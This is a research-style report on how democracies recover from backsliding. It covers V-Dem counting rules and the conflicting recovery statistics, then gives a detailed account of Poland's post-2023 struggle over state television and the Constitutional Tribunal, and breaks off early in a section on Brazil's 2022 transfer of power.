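# Democratic recoveries after backsliding and whether AI would block them

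## What democratic recovery is and how often it happens

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democracy by an elected government. The incumbent, meaning the leader or party in office, usually targets critical media and civic groups first, and later the courts and the bodies that run elections. Much of this happens through ordinary legislation, and elections continue. The best-known cases include Poland under the Law and Justice party, Brazil under Jair Bolsonaro, Hungary under Viktor Orbán, and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. In some countries voters have later removed the government responsible, and its successors have tried to repair the damage.

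Political scientists use a wider term, autocratization, for any substantial decline in democracy, fast or slow. It covers military coups as well as self-coups, in which an elected leader tries to seize powers that the constitution denies to the office. Breakdown is the point at which a country no longer meets the minimum standard of an electoral democracy, which is roughly that parties can compete freely and votes decide who governs. Recovery means that a backsliding government is removed and the institutions it damaged are then rebuilt. Removal can happen without rebuilding, often because of entrenchment, meaning changes that keep a government or its appointees in power even after voters turn against them. The standard example is a constitutional court full of loyalists on long terms.

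### How V-Dem turns ratings into episodes

Nearly all the counts of recovery rest on one dataset, from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks country experts to rate hundreds of features of political life, such as how far a government censors the press. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 4,200 contributors. A statistical model combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers elections, suffrage, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Democracy Index adds the checks that courts, parliament and the rule of law place on the executive.

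Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, set out the rules that turn these yearly scores into dated episodes. An episode of autocratization opens in a year when the electoral index falls by at least 0.01, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10. It closes when the index rises by 0.03 in a single year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without a movement of 0.01. Rises follow the mirror image of the same rules. If a rise begins within five years of the end of a fall, V-Dem treats the two as linked, and the pair is a U-turn. (The 2024 working paper calls it a "democratic turnaround" and keeps the letter U for countries that end within 0.10 of where they started. Those that end higher are J-shaped, those that end lower L-shaped.)

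A country's score can fall a long way while it remains a democracy, so breakdown needs a separate rule. V-Dem sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. Electoral autocracies hold multiparty elections that fall short of the democratic minimum. Panzano and Tomini (2026) explain in *Unity makes strength* that a breakdown requires a country to cross from democracy into autocracy and then either hold an election under the new regime or remain an autocracy for five years.

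Argentina shows that a one-year difference can determine whether V-Dem counts a recovery as a U-turn. After a coup in 1966, the country's electoral index fell from 0.52 to 0.10. Elections returned in 1973, and the score was 0.57 a year later. The score had stayed flat at the bottom for exactly five years, which is within V-Dem's limit, so V-Dem records a U-turn. The junta of 1976 held power for about as long, but the score stayed flat for six years, so V-Dem counts the return of democracy in 1983 as a separate event. Nord and colleagues concede that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but defend it on the grounds that most countries hold an election within that time. V-Dem also recalculates the whole series each year, so a country can gain or lose a past episode.

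### Three ways a decline can end

Opponents may stop the erosion before the country ceases to be a democracy. V-Dem puts Brazil and Poland in this group because both were still in its democratic categories when voters removed Bolsonaro in 2022 and Law and Justice in 2023. In other countries, democracy breaks down and later returns, as V-Dem judges happened in Zambia and the Maldives. In still others, such as Türkiye, it breaks down and has not returned.

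V-Dem uses the term "U-turn" inconsistently. Its policy brief on the subject reserves the term for a return after breakdown, so Poland and Brazil count instead as cases of breakdown averted. In the 2026 report, Nord and colleagues list both countries among ten U-turns under way, because the dating rules depend only on the direction in which the score is moving. A country that has avoided breakdown can also decline again. In January 2025 V-Dem still cited the United States as a democracy that had avoided breakdown, but the 2026 report lists it among 44 countries in decline.

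### Three counts that seem to conflict

Nord and Lindberg (2025), in the first version of that V-Dem brief, found that about 80 percent of democracies that start to autocratize break down, and that 42 percent of such episodes since 1994 ended in a rebound. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, re-examined V-Dem's turnarounds and found that nearly 90 percent of the recent ones did not last five years. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution*, found that only four of 25 backsliding countries had regained their earlier quality of democracy. All three teams used V-Dem scores, but they counted different outcomes among different sets of cases.

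| Study | What it counts | Denominator | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nord and Lindberg | Declines that began in democracies, 1994–2023 | 64 episodes, 49 of them with a known outcome | Democracy returns in a linked upswing | Over 80% of known outcomes are breakdowns; 42% of episodes rebound |
| Bianchi and colleagues | Turnarounds that ended in democracy, 1994–2022 | 21 turnarounds in the text, 19 by the percentages | Electoral index falls by no more than 0.05 over the next five years | 2 pass |
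| Somer and McCoy | Countries with a gradual decline since 1990 | 25 countries | Liberal index regains its original score; "sustained" if it holds for five years | 4 regain it, 1 sustains it |

The first study's 80 percent breakdown rate and 42 percent turnaround rate are compatible because a country that breaks down in year three of an episode and turns around in year six counts toward both. In its revised brief, V-Dem counts 41 breakdowns among 49 democracies with known outcomes (the first version had 40). The other eight survived. The breakdown rate excludes another 15 that are still sliding but have not broken down.

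The 42 percent figure is less reliable. V-Dem gives it as equivalent to 54 percent of all breakdowns, but the two shares cannot describe the same set of rebounds, because 42 percent of the brief's 64 episodes is 27 and 54 percent of its 41 breakdowns is 22. The underlying research does not settle which count is right, though it leans toward the lower one. With data one year older, Nord and colleagues found 32 recent turnarounds, of which 21 began in electoral democracies. If 22 is right, about a third of the episodes ended in a rebound. A fair estimate is between a third and two fifths.

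That article also contains a much higher headline figure, which people sometimes quote as the recovery rate for democracies. Since the mid-1990s, 32 of 46 finished episodes of decline (70 percent) turned around, compared with 66 of 158 (42 percent) in the decades before. The published version, *When autocratization is reversed* (2025), raises the recent share to 73 percent. But this count includes declines that began in autocracies, where a dictatorship becomes harsher and then returns to about where it was. It also leaves out the 40 episodes still running at the end of 2022, and a decline that nobody has reversed is more likely to be still running. Of the 44 turnarounds since 1900 in which the decline began in a democracy, 39 came after democracy had broken down, and almost all of those countries became democracies again.

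In V-Dem's latest data, which run to the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues count 28 countries now in decline that were democracies when the decline began. Of these, 15, or 54 percent, have broken down. This is not an improvement on 80 percent, because eight of the 13 countries that are still democracies entered the list only this year or last and are early in their decline.

Bianchi and colleagues start where V-Dem's count stops, at a country's return to democracy. They include only countries that had already returned, so their 90 percent figure is the relapse rate among recoveries and doesn't measure how many backsliding countries recover. By their count, more than 80 percent of such returns endured before 1994. Afterwards, only Mali and Malawi reached the five-year mark, and both ceased to be democracies in the sixth year.

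The exact failure rate is uncertain. The accepted manuscript gives 19 turnarounds before 1994 and 21 after, yet two successes make 10.5 percent only if the later group has 19 members. Five of the 21 ended in 2022, the last year of data, and the manuscript acknowledges that it is too early to judge them. Without those five, the success rate is two in 16. The same problem affects more cases than the manuscript allows for, because a recovery completed in 2019 could have failed a five-year test by 2022 but could not yet have passed it. Some of the "failures" may also be minor fluctuations, since the test permits a decline of only 0.05, half of what V-Dem requires before it calls any change substantial. The conclusion that recoveries are fragile is right, but a 90 percent failure rate is probably too high.

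Somer and McCoy use the strictest criteria for including a case. To count as backsliding, a decline must last at least five years, total at least 0.1 on the liberal index, and never exceed 0.084 in a year, which is the average yearly fall that coups produce. These criteria exclude the military takeovers and quick restorations that raise V-Dem's count of U-turns. Somer and McCoy therefore study slow, legalistic erosion, measure it on the index that includes courts, and count a country as recovered only when it fully regains its old score. Of the 25 countries, nine were still eroding when they wrote in April 2026. Six had begun to recover and then slid again, and another six had begun too recently to have fully recovered. The four successes were Guatemala, Poland, Czechia and Sri Lanka, though Czechia's 2025 election returned Andrej Babiš, under whom the country had earlier backslid, to power.

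Sri Lanka is the only recovery that Somer and McCoy call sustained, but Bianchi and colleagues treat it as a warning. Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers, then in 2018 dismissed the prime minister and tried to install the former strongman Mahinda Rajapaksa in the post. Sri Lanka's index score recovered, yet a president elected to restore democracy still attempted a power grab. Scores can improve before institutions do, which also raises doubt about Poland. It is one of the four, although the repair of its courts has stalled.

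These counts suggest that most democracies that decline enough to be counted stop being democracies for a time. A substantial minority regain democracy within a few years, but few of those have so far kept it for long. Full restoration is even rarer after gradual backsliding, though many of those cases are still unfolding.

### What went with survival

Panzano and Tomini studied why some democracies survive backsliding by comparing 69 episodes that began in democracies between 2000 and 2023. Democracy had not broken down in 43 of them. They used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for medium-sized samples. The researcher scores how far each case belongs to a set, such as "countries where judges or officials resisted", and an algorithm looks for combinations of sets whose members consistently share the outcome. A combination is "sufficient" if democracies with it reliably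 survive, and a condition is "necessary" if no democracy survives without it.

The five conditions were resistance by courts or civil servants, resistance by political parties (including splits inside the ruling party), peaceful protest, violent protest, and pressure from abroad. Most of the information came from the Democratic Erosion Event Dataset, which experts compile from press reports. One recorded event, such as a court ruling against the government, was enough to place a country more inside than outside the set of countries that met a condition.

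No single condition was necessary for democracy to survive. The most common route, found in 20 cases including Poland, Brazil and the United States, combined resistance by courts or officials, peaceful protest, and either resistance by opposition parties or foreign pressure. In another 15 cases, parties resisted without help from institutions and without violent protest. In South Korea, for example, mass demonstrations pushed the opposition to impeach President Park Geun-hye, and part of her own party voted in favour. This case is coded as lacking institutional resistance even though it took a Constitutional Court ruling to remove Park permanently, which shows that event counts are a crude measure. Courts and officials acted alone in two cases, including Peru. In the remaining combination, there was almost no organised resistance, and no violent protest or outside intervention. Moldova's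 democracy survived this way because its would-be autocrats lacked the means to take full control, while Iceland's result may be measurement noise, as the study acknowledges.

The sample includes many survivors partly because Panzano and Tomini lowered V-Dem's usual cut-off of 0.10 to 0.05, which brought in milder declines. They also counted an unfinished decline as a survival if no breakdown had yet occurred. Under the usual cut-off, the period contains 52 episodes, 27 with a breakdown and 25 without, and only seven of the 25 had finished. If the unfinished episodes are excluded, 27 of 34 broke down, which matches V-Dem's 80 percent. Two of the survivals were Mexico and Indonesia, which were still democracies at the end of 2023 but which Nord and colleagues now classify as electoral autocracies from 2024.

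Panzano and Tomini reran the analysis without unfinished cases, with other thresholds and with newer data. The broad alliance of courts, peaceful protest and parties held up best, while the other combinations appeared in some reruns but not others. The patterns were also weaker in sub-Saharan Africa, in Asia and the Pacific, and in very poor countries. Because Panzano and Tomini recorded which kinds of resistance accompanied survival, they cannot rule out that a weak incumbent both invites resistance from every side and fails for other reasons. The case for a broad alliance is therefore good, but it does not prove that building one will save a democracy.

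### Repair after the election

Removing the incumbent is the part of recovery with a known date. In *Democratic Recovery After Significant Backsliding*, Carothers and Carrier (2025) studied what happened after elections in Poland, Brazil, Zambia and Senegal brought in leaders who promised to restore democracy. In all four countries, the incumbent's defeat had been helped by civic groups that survived and kept telling citizens what was happening to their institutions, and by opposition parties that formed coalitions or reached beyond their usual voters. The roles of courts and foreign pressure varied a good deal.

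The new governments then stopped the threats and attacks on elections that had come from national leaders, lifted restrictions on media and civic life, pursued their predecessors' corruption and abuses, and tried to reform the institutions those predecessors had damaged. Institutional reform is the hardest of these tasks, and its difficulty depends on what the backsliding government left behind. Bolsonaro constantly attacked the courts but never managed to turn the attacks into institutional change, and a change of tone from new leaders undoes much of that kind of damage. It undoes little of the damage left by Law and Justice, which rewrote the rules of the judiciary and filled its posts.

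Bianchi and colleagues also describe a dilemma for governments that inherit captured institutions. If a new government follows due process, the loyalists its predecessor appointed can block reform for years. If it breaks the rules to remove them, it weakens the rule of law it came to restore and sets a precedent for the next autocrat.

Carothers and Carrier found other obstacles too. The defeated party fights back, society stays polarized, and voters who want jobs and lower prices may not reward a government for judicial reform. The new leaders may also come to like the expanded powers they inherited. Zambia fits this last concern. President Hakainde Hichilema's government began by decriminalizing criticism of the president, but Bianchi and colleagues report that it later obstructed opposition parties and passed an intrusive cybercrime law. Senegal has done no better on V-Dem's measure, and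 the 2026 report still lists it among the countries in decline.

Carothers and Carrier chose four countries where the incumbent lost, so their cases cannot show what makes incumbents lose. That would require comparing them with elections that similar oppositions failed to win. Their evidence about repair is stronger, because the four cases differ there and the differences correspond to the damage done.

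### Is there a ten-year limit?

V-Dem claims that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has returned to its previous level after more than ten years of decline. In successful cases, opponents on average halted the decline within about four years of its start and reversed it within six. V-Dem concludes that reversal becomes "close to impossible" after a decade.

The ten years cover only the period of decline, while the score keeps falling, and not any authoritarian rule that follows. V-Dem has not found a full return to democracy after a slow decline that lasted that long, but democracies can come back after more than ten years of dictatorship. Chile's democracy collapsed in the 1973 coup and returned in 1990. This is not a counterexample because the decline was quick, and under the five-year rule the return would not count as part of the same episode anyway.

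Long slides are also a selected group, because a slide that opponents reverse in year four never becomes a ten-year slide. Earlier resistance failed to stop the long ones, perhaps because the incumbent was popular or the opposition was hopeless from the start, and the same conditions would make a later reversal unlikely however much time had passed. Time surely matters too, since ten years is long enough to replace most senior judges and drive independent newspapers out of business. But the pattern alone cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of a bad starting position. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* (Chong and Gradstein, 2026) adds another reason for caution. Using V-Dem data for 202 countries from 1900 to 2024, it finds that autocracies' apparent durability advantage over democracies largely disappears after accounting for historical composition. The paper studies regimes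 in general, not long slides, so it does not refute V-Dem, but its finding fits poorly with the idea of a point of no return.

The sample is small as well, and its one possible exception is disputed. Nord and colleagues list Bolivia as a U-turn in progress, while Somer and McCoy count it among the countries that began to recover and then slid back. Hungary will be the better test. Its score on the liberal index had fallen by 0.451 since 2009, the largest drop among the current declines that V-Dem treats as stand-alone, and V-Dem had classed it as an electoral autocracy since 2018. Its government changed in 2026 after sixteen years, so an incumbent can lose well past the ten-year mark. But V-Dem's claim is about whether the country can regain its old level of democracy, which is a separate question.

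### The conditions, and the question about AI

Five conditions recur in this research. The first is an election that the opposition can still win, even if the contest is unfair. According to V-Dem, electoral integrity played a part in almost half of all U-turns between 2000 and 2023. The second is independent media, since voters cannot punish abuses they never hear about. The third is protest, which can push reluctant politicians to act but can also bring on harsher repression. The fourth is courts, which can block a power grab or confirm a removal. V-Dem rates them well above legislatures, which it thinks can do very little once a decline has begun. The fifth is elite defection, when politicians, officers, officials or business leaders stop supporting the incumbent, as members of Park's party did when they voted to impeach her. Poland, Brazil, South Korea, Hungary and Venezuela had these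 conditions to very different degrees, so comparing them is a way to find out which ones a recovery can do without.

None of the studies above treats artificial intelligence as a factor, and most of their cases predate AI systems capable enough to matter. An AI-enabled incumbent uses AI to hold on to power, for example through propaganda, surveillance or enforcement. The five conditions depend on voters, reporters, demonstrators, judges, and the soldiers and officials who carry out orders. Governments have so far been unable to persuade, watch or replace these people completely. The question is whether AI would let an incumbent do without their consent, or get around their resistance, so completely that a backsliding government could no longer be removed or its damage repaired. The answer may differ between conditions, and what governments already do with AI is a different kind of evidence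 from arguments about systems that nobody has built yet.

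## Poland's 2023 election and the unfinished repair of its courts

Law and Justice (PiS), a national-conservative party, won Poland's presidency and an outright parliamentary majority in 2015 and governed until December 2023. It never had the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution, so it worked through ordinary laws and appointments. Much of the damage its successors are trying to repair therefore consists of appointees who are still in their posts, some with years left to serve.

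### How PiS weakened the checks on its power

The Constitutional Tribunal can strike down laws. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects its 15 judges for nine-year terms. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, traces the present conflict to the autumn of 2015. In its last weeks in power, the government led by Civic Platform had the Sejm elect five judges, two of them to seats that would fall vacant only in December, after the new parliament met. PiS refused to recognise any of the five and elected five of its own, whom President Andrzej Duda swore in. The Tribunal, where longer-serving judges still had a majority, then ruled that three of the first five elections were valid and two were not. PiS ignored the ruling, so three of its judges held seats to which others had been validly elected. Poles call these three *dublerzy*, or understudies.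 PiS filled more seats as terms ended, and at the end of 2016 one of its nominees, Julia Przyłębska, became the Tribunal's president.

The National Council of the Judiciary (KRS) nominates judges to the other courts. Judges used to choose most of its members, but PiS gave that power to politicians in 2017–18 (Notes From Poland, *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges*, 2026). The Supreme Court held in 2019 that the council was no longer impartial and independent, and the European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in 2021. The council kept nominating judges, and about 3,000 now hold posts through its nominations. Each year of delay has added to the number of appointments that need to be resolved.

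PiS also lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, which threatened to remove about 40 percent of them. Carothers and Carrier write that these judges were replaced, but the government let them return in late 2018 after the EU Court of Justice ordered it to suspend the measure. A new chamber of the Supreme Court, the Chamber of Extraordinary Control and Public Affairs, lasted longer. It rules on whether national elections are valid, and its judges came through the remade council, so judges whose selection PiS had shaped would have the final say on any election that PiS lost.

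PiS similarly took control of state television by changing who made the appointments. It moved the power to choose the heads of public broadcasters to a new National Media Council, in which it had a majority, and loyalists took over the state television company, TVP.

The government also bought Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group that gives its operator access to nearly everything on a phone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that Pegasus had infected Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times between April and October 2019. Brejza was running Civic Platform's campaign for that autumn's parliamentary election, and TVP broadcast doctored versions of messages from the phone. The PiS leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, later confirmed that Poland had the software but denied that the authorities had used it against the opposition. In 2024 the new justice minister,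 Adam Bodnar, reported that Polish services had used it on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some of them may have been ordinary criminal suspects. Only nine of the cases were in 2022, so Pegasus probably mattered much more to the 2019 election than to the 2023 election, which PiS lost.

Carothers and Carrier judge that PiS did not limit its opponents' ability to operate and compete. The hacking of a campaign chief is a serious exception. But PiS didn't ban opposition parties or jail their leaders, and it left much of the private media alone.

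### How PiS lost in October 2023

PiS came first in the election of 15 October 2023 but lost its majority, which requires 231 seats. Its only plausible partner was Confederation, a far-right alliance, and together they had 212.

| List | Share of vote | Seats (of 460) |
|---|---|---|
| Law and Justice | 35.4% | 194 |
| Civic Coalition | 30.7% | 157 |
| Third Way | 14.4% | 65 |
| The Left | 8.6% | 26 |
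| Confederation | 7.2% | 18 |

Turnout reached 74.4 percent, the highest in any national election since the end of communist rule and almost 13 points more than in 2019. An Ipsos exit poll put turnout among voters under 30 at about 69 percent, up from 46 percent four years earlier. Many of them had come of age during the protests against a 2020 ruling by the PiS-controlled Tribunal that banned most of the remaining legal abortions. Opposition leaders also drew very large crowds in Warsaw in June and again two weeks before the vote.

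The opposition ran for the Sejm as three separate lists. The largest was Civic Coalition, built around Civic Platform and led by the former prime minister Donald Tusk. Third Way joined an agrarian party to a new centrist one, and the Left was a social democratic alliance. Many opposition supporters had wanted a single list, because Poland's method of allocating seats favours large ones. It gave PiS 42 percent of the seats for 35 percent of the votes. Third Way also risked winning no seats at all, because a coalition needs at least 8 percent of the vote. The argument for separate lists was that moderate conservatives who disliked both PiS and Tusk would have an alternative to vote for. Third Way's 14 percent is consistent with that argument, but how a single list would have done is unknown. In the Senate, where each district elects one member, the same parties agreed not to run against each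 other and left PiS with 34 of the 100 seats.

Voters could also still hear the opposition's case. TVN, an American-owned broadcaster with a popular evening news programme and a 24-hour news channel, kept operating, as did the daily *Gazeta Wyborcza* and large news websites such as Onet. TVN's survival under the same owner was partly luck. In 2021 the Sejm passed a bill that would have forced the owner to sell its controlling stake, but Duda vetoed it after pressure from the United States. PiS had more success in gaining control of local newspapers, because the state-controlled oil company Orlen had bought many of them.

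Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found the election competitive, with a wide choice for voters, but uneven. PiS had a clear advantage because it used state resources in its campaign and state television promoted it and was openly hostile to its opponents. The government also held a referendum on the same day, with questions close to its campaign themes. The referendum let state companies spend money on the government's message outside the campaign limits. Many opposition voters declined the referendum ballot, and turnout for it was below the 50 percent needed to make the result binding.

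PiS then left office, but slowly. Duda first asked the sitting prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, to form a government, and Tusk took over only in mid-December, after Morawiecki lost a confidence vote. The Supreme Court chamber that PiS had created ruled the election valid in January 2024.

The opposition therefore won without first recovering any of the institutions it had lost. It depended on two modest conditions, an honest vote count and the survival of rival media. It had to win the votes itself, with some help from high inflation and the abortion ruling. It also mattered that PiS was willing to leave office after losing, because an incumbent who refuses to leave can turn the same result into a crisis.

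### The takeover of state television

Tusk's coalition moved to replace TVP's management within a week of taking office. The legal route was through the National Media Council, whose members PiS had chosen for terms with years left, and any law to abolish the council would have needed Duda's signature. So on 19 December 2023 the culture minister, Bartłomiej Sienkiewicz, bypassed the council. Public broadcasters in Poland are companies wholly owned by the state, and he used the shareholder's powers under ordinary company law to dismiss their boards. TVP's news channel went off the air the next day while PiS politicians staged a sit-in at the company's offices.

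The government relied on a 2016 Tribunal ruling that PiS had acted unconstitutionally when it took the power to make appointments away from the National Broadcasting Council, which the constitution charges with protecting the public interest in broadcasting. The government argued that the National Media Council therefore had no valid claim to its powers. PiS replied that a statute in force gave that council the power to make appointments and that a minister cannot set a statute aside. The Tribunal had also issued an order forbidding the change before Sienkiewicz acted, but the government disregarded it because it did not regard the Tribunal as a lawful court. Poland's Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had opposed PiS's media policy for years, said the method raised serious legal doubts.

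Duda then vetoed a spending bill that included 3 billion zloty for public media. Sienkiewicz responded by putting the companies into liquidation, which let them keep operating under managers he appointed. A registry court initially refused to enter TVP's new board in the companies register, but later accepted the liquidation. The takeover ended PiS's control of the main state channel. It also set a pattern of treating a captured body as legally void and acting as though it did not exist, which the government later followed with the Tribunal.

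### The president's veto

Overturning a presidential veto takes three fifths of the votes in the Sejm, or 276 if every member votes. The coalition won 248 seats, and PiS alone had enough to block an override. (Hungary's new government started in 2026 with a much larger majority.) The Polish coalition could choose the prime minister, pass a budget and run the police, but it could not change the law on judges without the president. In 2024 Duda sent the government's bills on the judicial council and the Tribunal to the Tribunal for review, so the Tribunal got to decide whether its own reform was allowed.

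The coalition's plan depended on winning the presidency in 2025, but Tusk's candidate, the Warsaw mayor Rafał Trzaskowski, lost to Karol Nawrocki, a historian backed by PiS, by 49.1 percent to 50.9. Researchers also used the campaign for an experiment on AI persuasion. In February 2026 Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have let judges choose the judicial council's members again. The government intended to get round this veto too, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Prezydent zawetował reformę Krajowej Rady Sądownictwa. Co dalej z polskimi sądami?* (2026).

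Voters elected Nawrocki in a free contest eighteen months after PiS left power, knowing which side he was on, so these vetoes are not simply entrenchment. The presidential veto had also protected TVN when PiS ran the government. The Polish case is hard because a legitimate veto protects appointments that several courts have found unlawful.

### Two claims to one Tribunal

The coalition at first boycotted the Tribunal: it stopped publishing the court's rulings and left vacancies open. Szczerbiak calls this a policy of "total non-cooperation", while Sierakowski (2026), in *Poland's Constitutional Civil War*, a commentary sympathetic to the government, maintains that Tusk had sought a compromise with both presidents. In March 2026 the Sejm began to fill the seats of judges whose terms had ended normally, and by September it had elected eight of the 15 judges, giving the coalition a majority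 on paper.

Nawrocki and the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, kept that majority from taking effect. Nawrocki refused to swear in five of the eight judges, including Maciej Berek, a former minister and close ally of Tusk, and the five took their oaths in parliament instead. Święczkowski, a senior prosecutor in the PiS years who has been the Tribunal's president since 2024, then refused to let them hear cases. Prosecutors brought criminal charges over the exclusion, as Notes From Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026) reported in September.

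On Friday 30 October Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five, ordered Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, suspended for a month and declared that she was taking charge. Święczkowski was out of Warsaw and Nawrocki was leaving the country. She later said that the group had chosen the moment with the lowest social cost, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Kulisy wydarzeń w TK* (2026). Notes From Poland's *Chaos at Poland's constitutional court* (2026) reports that police ringed the building and kept Święczkowski out after his supporters had cut through the fence with a power tool, and that Nawrocki, on the way to Senegal, ordered his plane back to Warsaw. Nawrocki entered the building in the early hours and clashed physically with Korwin-Piotrowska. He and Święczkowski both called the takeover a coup d'état.

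The government's legal position is strongest on the oath. Under the constitution, the Sejm elects the judges, and no oath is mentioned for them. The requirement to swear "before the President" comes from a 2016 statute, which also treats a refusal to take the oath as resignation. Nawrocki and PiS argue that the five gave up their posts by swearing elsewhere. But the five had not refused to swear. They swore elsewhere because the president would not receive their oaths. If a president may do that at will, he has a veto over the Sejm's choice that the constitution does not provide. The Tribunal held in December 2015, before PiS controlled it, that the president must accept the oath of a properly elected judge without delay.

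The suspension of Święczkowski has a weaker legal basis. Korwin-Piotrowska relied on an article in the law on ordinary courts that allows the immediate suspension of a judge. Under that article, only the justice minister can suspend the president of a court. The constitutional lawyer Mateusz Radajewski, writing in Rzeczpospolita's *Co jeśli inny sędzia zarządzi przerwę w czynnościach Anny Korwin-Piotrowskiej?* (2026), argues that legislators deliberately withheld the power from fellow judges because a colleague might gain from using it. The minister has no authority over the Tribunal, so on this reading nobody can suspend its president. Korwin-Piotrowska answered that no official can be beyond the law, and that since Święczkowski could not rule on his own case, the power passed to the judge with the longest career in the legal professions, Korwin-Piotrowska herself. This is a stronger argument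 for someone having the power than for her having it. Polish lawyers are divided, and at least one former president of the Tribunal saw a theoretical basis for the order.

Everything the new leadership did next depends on that suspension. The Tribunal's general assembly needs two thirds of its judges, normally ten of 15, according to Notes From Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). Only the eight new judges attended on 3 November. Their supporters excluded the two suspended judges and the last remaining understudy from the total, which left 12 and made eight exactly enough. If either suspension was invalid, the assembly was at least one judge short. If the five were not yet judges, it had only three members. One of Święczkowski's lawyers offered to meet "three judges and five lawyers", according to Rzeczpospolita's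 *Sędziowie TK zakończyli wysłuchanie ws. immunitetów Święczkowskiego i Sochańskiego* (2026).

These procedural disputes reflect a disagreement about the whole period since 2015. The government regards its measures as transitional justice. It argues that the understudies, their successors and two irregularly chosen presidents compromised the Tribunal so that its rulings bind no one, and it cites judgments from the human rights court in Strasbourg and the EU Court of Justice. The 2021 Strasbourg case concerned a panel that included one understudy, a narrower defect than the government alleges, although the EU court's criticism went further. PiS and Nawrocki reply that the 2015 elections corrected an attempt by Civic Platform to pack the court before leaving office, that the Tribunal exceeded its powers when it ruled on them, and that a government cannot choose which judgments to obey. They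 add that the coalition itself broke the rules by leaving seats empty. This last complaint has some merit, because the coalition waited more than two years before electing any judges and so contributed to the shortage at the Tribunal it later called paralysed.

### The November proceedings and the veto

On the day of the takeover, prosecutors had asked the Tribunal to lift Święczkowski's immunity. Their allegations about his time as national prosecutor, between 2016 and 2022, include the misuse of surveillance material and the disclosure of classified information in connection with the Pegasus investigation. They also accuse him of obstructing the new judges. On 18 November the assembly lifted his immunity and Sochański's, as Rzeczpospolita's *Już wszystko wiadomo. Zgromadzenie Ogólne TK zdecydowało o losie Święczkowskiego* (2026) reported, but it refused to let prosecutors arrest Święczkowski.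 Korwin-Piotrowska said they had not shown that an arrest was necessary, according to Gazeta.pl's *Prokuratura chciała aresztu Święczkowskiego. Sędzia TK wskazała problem*. She had earlier rejected another of their motions because of formal defects. The new leadership evidently did not grant the government everything it asked for, though the refusals do not settle whether it had the authority to decide.

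Eight days later a disciplinary panel extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Zawieszenie Święczkowskiego. TK zarządził przerwę w czynnościach służbowych na 12 miesięcy* (2026), two of the panel's three members were among the five whom Nawrocki had refused to swear in. Święczkowski's lawyer wanted them excluded from the hearing altogether, arguing that a person who is not a judge cannot be recused. Święczkowski spent part of that day outside the Tribunal, calling on the police to let him and the "legal judges" in.

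On 30 November Nawrocki vetoed the government's main judicial reform, a bill to settle the status of the roughly 3,000 judges appointed through the remade council. The bill would have annulled the council's resolutions on their appointments and rerun the competitions before a lawfully formed council, though it would have treated different groups of judges differently. It would also have abolished the Chamber of Extraordinary Control. Nawrocki objected that the bill would "divide judges into better and worse" and undermine the president's constitutional power to appoint them. Waldemar Żurek, who had succeeded Bodnar as justice minister, replied that the president did not care about citizens' right to an independent court, according to WP Wiadomości's *Żurek komentuje weto. "Dla prezydenta ważny jest chaos"* (2026).

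Judges disagree about the veto as well. Rzeczpospolita's *Będą kary i nie ma złudzeń. Co czeka Polskę po wecie prezydenta* (2026) quotes Marek Antas, who heads an association of graduates and trainees of the state school for judges and prosecutors. Antas called the veto a good decision because in some courts as many as 90 percent of the judges took office after 2017, and demoting or removing them would have brought those courts to a halt. Jacek Tylewicz, of the judges' association Themis, called it disastrous because litigants will keep challenging rulings by judges whose status is in doubt. Poland also faces claims at the Strasbourg court, which found in November 2023 that the country's way of appointing judges violated the European Convention on Human Rights and told it to fix the problem. Shortly before the veto, the court announced that it would resume similar cases, in which compensation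 could total 200 million zloty.

Repair has therefore required a Sejm majority, a president willing to sign laws and receive oaths, and a head of the Tribunal willing to seat new judges, all at the same time. The coalition had only the majority. Poland has tried both options in the dilemma Bianchi and colleagues describe, following the rules and breaking them. More than two years of vetoes and boycott left the disputed judges in place. The use of force then changed who occupied the Tribunal's building but left two rival leaderships, each with supporters who regard the other as illegal. Szczerbiak warns of "legal dualism", in which people accept or reject a court's authority according to their politics. Tylewicz expects further bills to be vetoed and thinks that only a judgment from the Constitutional Tribunal could settle the judges' status for good. A judgment from the present Tribunal would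 persuade few people on Nawrocki's side, and a future PiS government could cite the coalition's own precedent to justify ignoring it.

The veto also left the Chamber of Extraordinary Control in existence. The present government does not accept the chamber as a proper court, but unless the law changes, the chamber will rule on whether the next parliamentary election, due in 2027, is valid.

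## Brazil's 2022 transfer of power and its test in 2026

PiS left office after it lost, and its successors' troubles began afterwards. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro had changed few laws that a successor would need to undo, but he tried to stay in power after losing the presidential runoff of 30 October 2022. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a former president from the left-wing Workers' Party (PT), beat him by 50.9 percent to 49.1. The gap was 2.1 million votes out of almost 119 million, the narrowest in any presidential runoff since military rule ended in 1985. Bolsonaro then sought the armed forces' help, but two of their three commanders refused.

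### The campaign against the voting machines

Brazilians vote on electronic machines that are not connected to the internet. When voting ends, each machine prints a tally, and officials post a copy at the polling station. Any party can add up the printed tallies and compare them with the published totals. Nobody has found evidence of fraud since the machines came into use in 1996.

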